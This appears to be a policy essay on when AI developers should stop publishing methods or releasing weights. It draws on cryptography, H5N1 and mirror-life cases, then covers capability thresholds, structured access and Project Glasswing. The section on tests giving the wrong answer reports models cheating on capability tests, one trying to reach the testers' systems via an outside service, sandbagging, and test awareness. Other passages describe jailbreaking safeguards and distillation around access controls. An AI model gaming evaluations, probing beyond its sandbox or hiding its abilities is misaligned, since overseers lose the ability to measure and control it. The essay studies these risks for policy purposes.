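Restricting public-key cryptography would have greatly weakened defence. A 1981 study for the US Commerce Department, published by NTIA, argued that the vulnerability of civilian electronic communications might itself be a growing threat to national security. Public-key cryptography now protects online banking and much private communication. If the NSA had kept it secret, people who needed this protection would have lost more than foreign governments.

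### H5N1 bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed roughly half of those known to have caught it. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Both teams submitted papers on the work to journals.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, then had to decide what to do about two finished papers. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that its members deliberated for five and a half weeks, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November 2011 they recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication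 of Mutant-Flu Studies*, by Butler and Ledford, explains that besides terrorism, the board feared the details would draw more laboratories into the research and make an accident more likely.

*Nature*'s editor called the US government's recommendation to omit details from two H5N1 studies unprecedented. One research team disagreed with it but sent *Science* a revised version of its paper, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. Some of the findings were already public, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta that September. There was also no secure way to give the full details to the health officials and scientists who needed them.

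Four months later the board reversed itself. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some clarifications. The majority had learned that the mutations described did not seem to make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the information could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding it would damage cooperation with places where the virus was circulating. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone make a dangerous virus, and that existing surveillance was too slow to benefit much from it. Both papers were published in 2012.

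The board also concluded that reviewers should look for such problems early in a project, well before a paper is ready. Government oversight likewise moved from papers to experiments. A March 2012 policy required agencies to review the risky research they funded. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review.

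The rules have kept changing since. A broader policy was due to begin on 6 May 2025, but a presidential order overtook it, according to Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). That September, Reason (2025) reported that the government had missed the order's deadlines for new restrictions. The government issued a replacement policy in July 2026. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) summarises it as a ban on federal funding for the most dangerous experiments, with an independent body to review doubtful cases. The policy is not meant to stop researchers from publishing.

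CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the ban was to take effect in mid-November and does not yet cover privately funded work. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban will make outbreaks harder to fight. Even some supporters of tighter rules think its wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Almost fifteen years after the two papers, scientists still disagree about which experiments are too dangerous.

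### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that doing so might be possible within 10 to 30 years. They feared that such bacteria would escape the immune systems of people, animals and perhaps plants, as well as the viruses and amoebae that normally keep bacteria in check.

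Earlier enthusiasts had seen this separation from ordinary life as a safety feature. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes their hope that mirror organisms would be unable to interact with other living things and therefore useful for industry. Some of the scientists who issued the warning had worked towards mirror cells. Two of the 38 later wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all work to make mirror bacteria had stopped.

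In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. They want work on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these could make good medicines and cannot reproduce. The 2026 American funding policy explicitly covers the creation of mirror organisms. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), both founding members of the NSABB, find it reassuring that this debate is happening well before any dangerous experiment. They contrast it with the flu debate, which began only after scientists had made the viruses.

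Starting early has not settled where research should stop. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, describes a worry that research on mirror molecules and separate efforts to build an ordinary cell from scratch could together show someone how to make a mirror cell. Laboratories have already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material. Each of these projects has good uses by itself, so a rule against making the cell may still allow most of the steps toward it. Waiting also limits what scientists can learn. A British government meeting, quoted in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, concluded that scientists won't understand many of the risks unless mirror life comes into being.

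### What people restricted, and when

| Case | When restriction came | Who had the knowledge | What people restricted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Nearly two years after the first published result | Academic biologists | Two kinds of experiment | Rules replaced most of the pause after seven months, and NIH later relaxed them |
| Cryptography | After the central idea was public | A few dozen researchers and the NSA | Patents, grants and papers | Secrecy orders ended within months; review stayed voluntary |
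| H5N1 | After both teams had written their papers | Two teams, their reviewers and part of a conference audience | Details of results, later funding for experiments | The board reversed its advice after four months; rules on funding kept changing |
| Mirror bacteria | Perhaps 10 to 30 years before anyone could make them | Nobody has all of it; many laboratories have parts | Attempts to make the organism | Known attempts stopped, and the restraint still holds in late 2026 |

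In three of the four cases, people tried to restrict work after it was finished and partly known. This is a bad sign for a policy that depends on restricting research at the right moment. Danger is hard to see in a field's early work and becomes obvious when someone gets a result. By then, that person usually has a paper to publish and colleagues who have heard about the result.

Restrictions on experiments worked better than restrictions on sharing results. Berg's letter stopped work for months and the mirror-life warning has apparently stopped work for nearly two years, while attempts to keep cryptography and flu results secret mostly failed. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because scientists who could do the work themselves led both successful calls to stop. The four cases also leave out secrecy that began early and lasted, as much of it did in nuclear weapons research. Historians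 have less to study in such cases because successful secrecy rarely causes public debate.

The restriction was also much easier to reverse than publication would have been. The NSABB could change its mind in March 2012 after a delay of four months. If it had recommended full publication in November, it could not have withdrawn the information in March. A short delay is therefore sensible when reviewers are unsure and expect to learn more soon. Setting an end date helps. In his letter, Berg asked for a pause until a conference, whereas the 2014 funding pause had no fixed end and lasted three years.

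### When does publication help defenders?

The cryptography and flu cases differ in what defenders could do with the published knowledge. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses this difference as the basis of a method for judging whether publication will help attackers or defenders more.

Publication helps attackers less if they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another, or if they could not use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. A professional locksmith gains little from a published master key design because he could work it out himself, and a pickpocket gains nothing from a centrifuge design because he could not build one.

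Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publication would tell defenders anything new, how many more people would work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how hard it would be to put in place. For software flaws, the answers usually favor publication. A programmer can often write a fix in weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. This is why security researchers commonly warn the software's maker privately and publish the flaw later.

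Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Landlords could protect themselves fully only by giving up master keys, so locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Nuclear weapons and some viruses, for which nobody can make a vaccine, are the hardest to defend against. Knowing how to build a centrifuge for enriching uranium, for example, does not help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

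Shevlane and Dafoe were writing soon after OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2, when both sides of the debate over openness were borrowing arguments from computer security. They thought those arguments often fit AI less well than people assumed, because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in familiar voices, which no software update can change. Automatic detection might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade detectors. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security.

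### What carries over to AI

Shevlane and Dafoe's questions have different answers for different AI threats. When a model can find software flaws, defenders can use the same ability to fix them, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview. But the fix has to reach users before attackers can exploit the flaw, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest that this is getting harder. A model that could help someone design a dangerous virus would be closer to the H5N1 case, because a vaccine would take months at best and might be impossible. Developers should therefore consider what each model can do and how quickly anyone could respond, rather than make a single judgement about whether AI has become "dangerous".

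The answers also depend on what the developer shares. Shevlane and Dafoe expect a new scientific insight to help the most capable groups, code to help less capable ones, and weights to help people who could not pay for training. This is another reason to decide separately about methods and weights.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to take. They reject the argument, often used by AI developers, that publishing something does little harm if someone else will soon publish it anyway. If ten laboratories each publish because the other nine might, all ten will publish even if each would have preferred that nobody did. This reasoning is a good basis for a norm, but it is less useful for predicting what one developer achieves by holding back, which still depends on what the others do.

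Their method covers deliberate misuse, with some suggestions about accidents. It leaves out the wider benefits of science and effects such as military instability, so a developer could pass all their tests and still make the race closer in the way Bostrom fears.

The cryptography review system would not transfer easily to AI as a whole. It dealt with a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject as well as anyone. A single large AI conference now accepts thousands of papers. Review might work better for the few companies that build frontier models, since each could examine its own research before publishing. They would understand the research as well as the NSA understood cryptography, but unlike the NSA they would be judging their own work.

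The mirror-life case is the most encouraging, though it may be the hardest to copy. Scientists gave up a distant goal that few of them were pursuing, and they could continue their profitable work on mirror molecules. AI companies would have to restrict their main product while competitors were selling theirs. The *Think Global Health* article explains that scientists could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but that someone with moderate training could remove this safeguard. Safeguards built into open-weight AI models have the same weakness.

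The NSABB wanted to give sensitive details of the flu research only to the right people and had no way to do it, whereas an AI company can let selected users work with a model without giving them its weights. Weights are also too large to reveal in a conference talk. A company that recognises the danger only after training a model may therefore still have time to keep it private, if its security is good. Training methods are much more like the older cases, because by the time a developer sees that a technique is dangerous, many of its staff will know it.

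## At what capability should a developer stop publishing or releasing?

A company can decide in advance how capable a model must be before the company keeps it private. Nobody can measure danger directly, so the company has to rely on indirect measures. It can test for particular dangerous abilities, count the computing power used in training, compare the model with those already public, check how well the model's safeguards work, or track how much AI speeds up the company's own research. A model can exceed the threshold on one of these measures and fall well short on another.

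### Testing for dangerous abilities

The leading developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a developer changes how it handles a model. Each threshold is usually tied to a specific severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI identifies the abilities a model would need to cause such harm, then runs automated tests for them. It can also use outside experts or laboratory studies to get better evidence. An internal group of senior staff reviews the results and advises the company's leadership, which decides what to do.

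OpenAI defines two levels of capability that require safeguards. A model at the "High" level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI says it won't deploy one without strong safeguards. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even while OpenAI is still developing it.

GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical rating, because of its hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because a perfect score doesn't show how much further a model could go, and because OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the test material in training, it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra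 discovered and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In trials led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A model can therefore reach Critical and still go on sale, provided it has the stronger safeguards OpenAI requires at that level. For Astra, OpenAI had paused some training, limited the most advanced hacking functions to selected testers, and added monitoring that can stop the model mid-task. Most of these safeguards work only while Astra runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the model could hardly meet the same standard if anyone could download it. This means that one capability threshold can allow a hosted service but rule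 out open weights.

### The thresholds of three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cover many of the same topics as OpenAI's framework. The table shortens their definitions.

| Ability | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: meaningfully helps novices make a known threat. Critical: helps an expert make a highly dangerous new one, or makes a threat without human help | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A further threshold covers replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale (also covers radiological and nuclear weapons) |
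| Hacking | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets | No separate threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: full automation, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Replaces all research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | Substantially speeds up AI progress. A higher level covers automating any research team's work at similar cost |
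| Escaping human control | Under study, with no threshold yet | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of control |

Google DeepMind also has an exploratory threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale. After Astra and a separate incident involving its models and Hugging Face, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its framework would have to change.

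The three companies treat the release of weights quite differently. OpenAI counts it as a change that can require a new assessment, in which testers should train the model further, as an attacker could. Google DeepMind mentions open weights mainly as an exception. It may accept weaker security than it recommends if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, has no rule about releasing them. But it recommends that developers of dangerous models show that stolen weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. An open release gives everybody what a thief would get, so it could hardly meet that standard. (Meta, which has released many open-weight models, has a framework of its own.)

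The thresholds affect security most directly. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each threshold, on a scale developed by RAND. For weapons, hacking and manipulation, it recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends a higher level for models that substantially speed up AI research, and a still higher one for models that automate it. OpenAI requires strong security at its High capability threshold, and says it will halt development at its Critical threshold until it has specified adequate protection. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections but only recommends the strictest measures unless its competitors also commit to them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place.

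None of the three policies sets a threshold for publishing methods. Anthropic's policy lets it remove details of its training methods from its public risk reports, and OpenAI's lets it shorten its disclosures for similar reasons, but neither policy requires these omissions. A company could protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service while its researchers published the training recipe, without breaking any of these rules.

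### Why the line has to be below the danger point

People who download a model keep improving it, so OpenAI treats one round of tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do.

If outsiders raise a released model's effective capability by 20% a year, a model released at 75% of the threshold reaches it in about 19 months. In general, a model released at a fraction *s* of the threshold reaches it after ln(1/*s*) / ln(1 + *g*) years, where *g* is the yearly growth rate of its capability.

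| Capability at release | 20% growth a year | 50% growth a year | 100% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the threshold | 46 months | 21 months | 12 months |
| 75% of the threshold | 19 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| 90% of the threshold | 7 months | 3 months | 2 months |

A developer that wanted three years of safety at 20% growth a year would have to stop releasing at 58% of the threshold. No real test can establish that a model is 58% of the way to helping someone make a weapon. The growth rates are also illustrative, and improvement may come in jumps. Still, the example shows that a margin that looks generous can disappear within a year if outsiders improve models quickly.

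Developers already use margins to cover the time between tests. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn it when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Anthropic's original policy had a sixfold buffer, which the company replaced with informal estimates in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was too immature to determine exactly how large a buffer should be. These margins have to last only until the next test, when the company can restrict a hosted model, whereas the margin on an open release has to last as long as anyone has a reason to use the model, usually until a stronger open-weight model replaces it.

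### Counting training compute

A developer can count the computing operations used to train a model and estimate the number before training starts, so a threshold based on training compute gives more warning than any other. A regulator can also check the figure against the developer's chips and electricity bills, whereas the results of a dangerous-capability test are much easier to dispute.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Below that threshold, developers of free and open-source models are exempt from much of the technical documentation that others must prepare, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Developers of systemic-risk models don't get this exemption, and they must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model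 from theft. But the Act does not forbid them to release the model's weights.

A training-compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models to test first, but a poor way to decide when to stop releasing them. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, as RAND's figures imply, an ability that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about 27 months. Developers can also improve a model without much more training compute by distilling a stronger model into it or letting it reason for longer when it answers. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities without as much extra training as before. Specialised biology tools may be dangerous even when they are small.

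In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the risks of open-weight models but not to restrict those then available. The government would gather and evaluate evidence and act if the danger became great enough, but NTIA did not settle what findings would justify action.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned this advice. His AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models and assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier systems, including foreign ones. CAISI's later tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are the kind of monitoring NTIA had in mind. But both models come from Chinese companies, so an American ban on releasing weights would not have stopped either one.

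### Comparing a model with those already public

A developer can also stop when its next release would be much more capable than the models people can already use. Outsiders can measure this threshold better than most other thresholds because anyone can test the public models. The developer only has to compare its own model's results with those of the public models.

All three companies allow for such comparisons. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under its framework, OpenAI must first confirm that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, if such a comparison plays a major part in a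 decision to go ahead. It has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks from other developers' models.

These conditions make it less likely that many small increases in risk, each acceptable when judged by marginal risk alone, will add up to a large one. That can still happen, because the least careful developer sets the level that others compare themselves with. The comparison can also mislead when the existing model is available only through a hosted service, because an open-weight release with the same abilities still adds risk.

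### Testing the safeguards

If danger depends on how far a model's abilities exceed its protections, a developer could stop releasing models when its safeguards are no longer strong enough for those abilities. Testers measure the strength of safeguards by trying to get past them. The UK government reported in December 2025 that testers at its AI Security Institute needed minutes to find a general way past one model's safeguards and several hours for a later generation, about 40 times as long. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

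A company can do some of this testing itself. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it has met its goal of finding ways past its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. This comparison is useful because hundreds of outsiders working for a reward resemble determined attackers fairly well, though they are less like a government with a large team and years to work.

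A developer's models can outpace its safeguards without crossing any agreed capability threshold. In late November 2026, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company can pause like this because it still controls the weights.

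The test is much stricter for open weights. Astra refused 91.5% of requests when OpenAI tested whether it could be tricked into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model. If the weights were public, retraining could remove those refusals, so a developer should ask what a released model could do without its safeguards. By this standard, developers would have to stop releasing weights well before they stopped offering hosted access.

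### Measuring how much research AI does

The thresholds for AI research come closest to Bostrom's concern, because AI that speeds up its own development brings the critical stage nearer and makes a lead in methods more valuable. A company can measure how fast its models are improving and how much of that speed comes from AI, but hardly anyone else can, since the evidence is inside the company. Google DeepMind sees one advantage in companies measuring this themselves. A company may underestimate how hard criminals will work to misuse its models, but nobody is likely to put much more effort into using them for AI research than the company itself.

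Developers cannot easily tell how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic sets its threshold at double the normal rate, meaning as much progress in one year as it would otherwise expect in two. If normal progress multiplied a developer's effective computing power by nine each year, double the rate would multiply it by 81. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and July 2026, and says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, a company has not crossed the threshold if AI greatly speeds up its research but other sources of progress have slowed, so that the overall pace stays the same.

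METR's study of Anthropic shows how hard the threshold is to apply. The study's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is just below Anthropic's threshold, but the range of uncertainty extends well above it, so even an unusually thorough outside study could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR's baseline also differs somewhat from Anthropic's, which is the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models.

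OpenAI's red line is further away. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that if OpenAI waits until progress has been five times as fast for several months, about three years' worth of progress could build up before it acts. It adds that OpenAI has not defined what counts as a generation of improvement, and that outside evaluators did not test GPT-5.5's ability to self-improve. OpenAI would also count a "superhuman research-scientist agent" as crossing the line, which might give an earlier warning if somebody recognised one. The critique proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that models can complete tasks that take a skilled person two months, with a 50% success rate. This threshold would be easier to check, but it would not directly measure how much models speed up research.

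For now, a developer usually decides for itself whether it has crossed its own capability threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's latest version, finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that governments pass laws with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. As chief executive of Anthropic, he would be subject to such limits himself. Such a law would need a measurement that the companies have not yet managed to define.

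### Why methods need a different line

A tester can ask a model to plan an attack and grade the answer, but there is no equivalent test for a paper. A method's effects depend on the computing power, data and other methods that readers combine it with, and some of those methods may not exist yet. Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, would have passed a safety review at the time because the models it described were mainly for translating languages.

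Reviewing papers one at a time also misses the combined effect of their methods. If five papers each let developers do 30% more with the same computing power, and the gains are independent, developers can do about 3.7 times as much with all five. A reviewer who considers each paper by itself could reasonably conclude that none is dangerous.

A developer can measure how much a method would help its rivals by training two models that differ only in whether they use the method and comparing how much computing power they need. Some methods save more in larger training runs, so a small experiment would underestimate them. The developer would also have to judge how soon others might discover the method and how close the critical stage was.

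A developer may have reason to stop releasing weights and stop publishing methods at different capability levels. If a model can help people make weapons, that is a reason to withhold its weights, but not necessarily a general method used to train it. The case for withholding methods becomes much stronger when AI starts to speed up AI research substantially, because rivals could then turn a borrowed method into further progress more quickly. A company could stop publishing such methods when its models reach its existing threshold for AI-research capability. It would still need a way to release safety research that reveals something about how its models work.

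### When tests give the wrong answer

Any capability threshold that depends on testing a model assumes that the model does its best and follows the rules. AISI has found models cheating on its capability tests. In one hacking test, which the testers had made impossible by setting it up wrongly, the model kept trying and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems. It did no damage. AISI treats the number of cheating attempts it detects as a minimum, since its monitor may miss some. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is at the task the testers meant to set.

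A model could also hide what it can do. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and says it will respond by finding test methods that overcome it, or by assuming the highest plausible level of ability. That assumption makes little difference if the model is far from a threshold, but near one it may alone determine whether the developer releases the model.

Another problem with testing a model's behaviour is that the model may detect the test. AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Good behaviour in those cases is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves when it treats the situation as real, though the finding doesn't show that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

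Excluding cases in which a model suspects it is being tested can greatly weaken the evidence. A developer that runs 1,000 independent cases and sees no bad behaviour can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If it trusts only the 4% of cases in which the model showed no suspicion, it has 40 cases, and the limit rises to about 7%. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 without writing it down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

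A developer that hosts its model can keep monitoring it for problems in real use after release, as OpenAI does with Astra. For an open-weight model, the tests before release are nearly all the evidence the developer will have when it makes a decision it can't reverse. Unreliable tests are therefore a stronger reason for caution about releasing weights than about offering a hosted service.

### Closing too early and closing too late

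A developer that stops publishing or releasing too early gives up the benefits of openness without gaining any safety, while stopping too late may give a dangerous ability to anybody who wants it. How low the capability threshold should be depends on how the harms of these two mistakes compare.

In a simple model, each month of closing too early forgoes benefits worth *b*, and each month of closing too late does harm *h*. The developer should close when the probability that its releases have become dangerous reaches *b* / (*b* + *h*). If *b* and *h* are equal, it should wait until the probability is 50%. If *h* is nine times *b*, it should close at 10%, and if *h* is ninety-nine times *b*, at 1%. Waiting for proof makes sense only if closing late does almost no harm. OpenAI followed a cautious rule of this kind in August, when it strengthened Astra's security because it could not rule out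 the Critical level.

*h* is smaller for a hosted service, because the developer can withdraw access as soon as it discovers the mistake. Harm from open weights can continue for years after the developer stops releasing them, so the developer should close at a lower probability.

Caution has drawbacks for hosted models too. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored, and its stronger security has delayed research. Google DeepMind weighs such drawbacks separately for each capability threshold. For models that greatly help hackers, it thinks the highest levels of security are probably not worth the loss of innovation, because automated defences can respond if someone steals the weights. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends exceptional security despite that loss, because there may be no effective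 defence against someone who uses a stolen model to build much more powerful ones.

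## How can a developer close in steps?

A developer that reaches a capability threshold can close gradually. It can delay publishing its papers, leave some unpublished, release only its older models, or limit who may use the newest one. OpenAI did the reverse in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages.

### Publishing later

The mildest step is to publish everything after a delay. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

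Berkowitz writes in a blog post that the company replied that researchers learn early in its process what they can publish, which avoids wasted effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) adds that the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

Delaying publication by six months can protect a useful lead. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months, a rival using six-month-old methods needs about 1.7 times as much computing power as the leader. A delay also makes it easier to close completely later. A developer with a six-month embargo has six months of unpublished work on the day it stops publishing, whereas one that published immediately has none. If secrets have a half-life of one year, about 85% of that work would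 still be secret.

A fixed-length embargo delays every paper equally, however dangerous it is. Six months is too long for a harmless result and too short for a method that could matter for a decade. Security researchers can wait for a software flaw to be fixed before they publish it, but a developer can't do the same with a powerful training method because there is no fix for it.

### Publishing safety work and withholding the rest

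A developer can also publish research that makes AI safer and withhold research that makes it more capable. In principle this keeps the kind of openness that Bostrom values most, but companies often leave out details of their safety work. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted in *Deep Ignorance* that several leading developers had mentioned removing harmful material from their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how they did it or how they checked that it worked.

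The main objection is that safety and capability research are hard to separate. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make AI do what people want. The technique later helped turn language models into popular products. Similarly, a program that helps a developer find and remove dangerous documents could help somebody else collect them.

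This objection is strong for training techniques but weak for test results. A report that a model cheated in 5% of tests gives a competitor almost nothing to build with. Even for techniques, a small gain to rivals may be acceptable. At the same eight-month halving rate, a safety method that also saves rivals 2% of their computing power gives them about a week of ordinary progress, while one that saves 10% gives them about five weeks. A developer could reasonably publish the first method almost regardless of its safety value, but would have to think harder about the second.

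### Releasing older or smaller models

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. Alibaba does something similar with its smaller models, and Meta has both open and closed models in its Muse family. Releases like these let researchers study the inside of a model that was recently among the best, and they let users keep it after the developer retires it.

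A year-old model usually adds little risk or benefit, because stronger open-weight models already exist. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was available before Grok 2.5.

An old or small model can still be dangerous in absolute terms, even when newer or larger models are more capable. Suppose a developer always releases weights after twelve months. If in January 2027 its model first becomes able to help people make weapons, the developer will give everyone that ability in January 2028. Small models can be dangerous too, because they soon catch up with older large ones. A developer that releases old or small models therefore still needs a capability threshold for them.

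### Controlling who can use a model

With structured access, a developer can give different people different versions of the same model. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against dangerous requests. It gives a limited group of defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners.

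Users get most of a model's everyday value this way, but they can't study its internal workings, run it on private machines or keep it if the company withdraws it.

The controls can also fail. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a few outsiders got into the restricted Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Distillation is another way around the controls. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 with the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If the accusation is right, some of Fable's abilities reached an open-weight model even though Anthropic kept Fable's weights secret.

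### Giving defenders a head start

When a model can find software flaws, its developer can let defenders use it before anyone else. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced this arrangement for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

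The partners found flaws much faster than people could fix them. Anthropic reported on 22 May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla has staff who fix Firefox, but volunteers maintain much open-source software. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, while Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to turn one known Windows flaw into a working attack.

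In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that maintainers had patched so few flaws and that Anthropic refused to release details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, because details of an unfixed flaw help attackers. Its normal policy is to publish a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

Anthropic also published a cryptographic hash for many of the unfixed flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the contents, but it lets people check later that nobody changed them. A hash can prove that Anthropic had written something down by a certain date, but outsiders still have to wait to learn whether the flaw was serious.

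Secrecy also slowed the defenders. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred partners from sharing what they found, then changed this rule after about a month.

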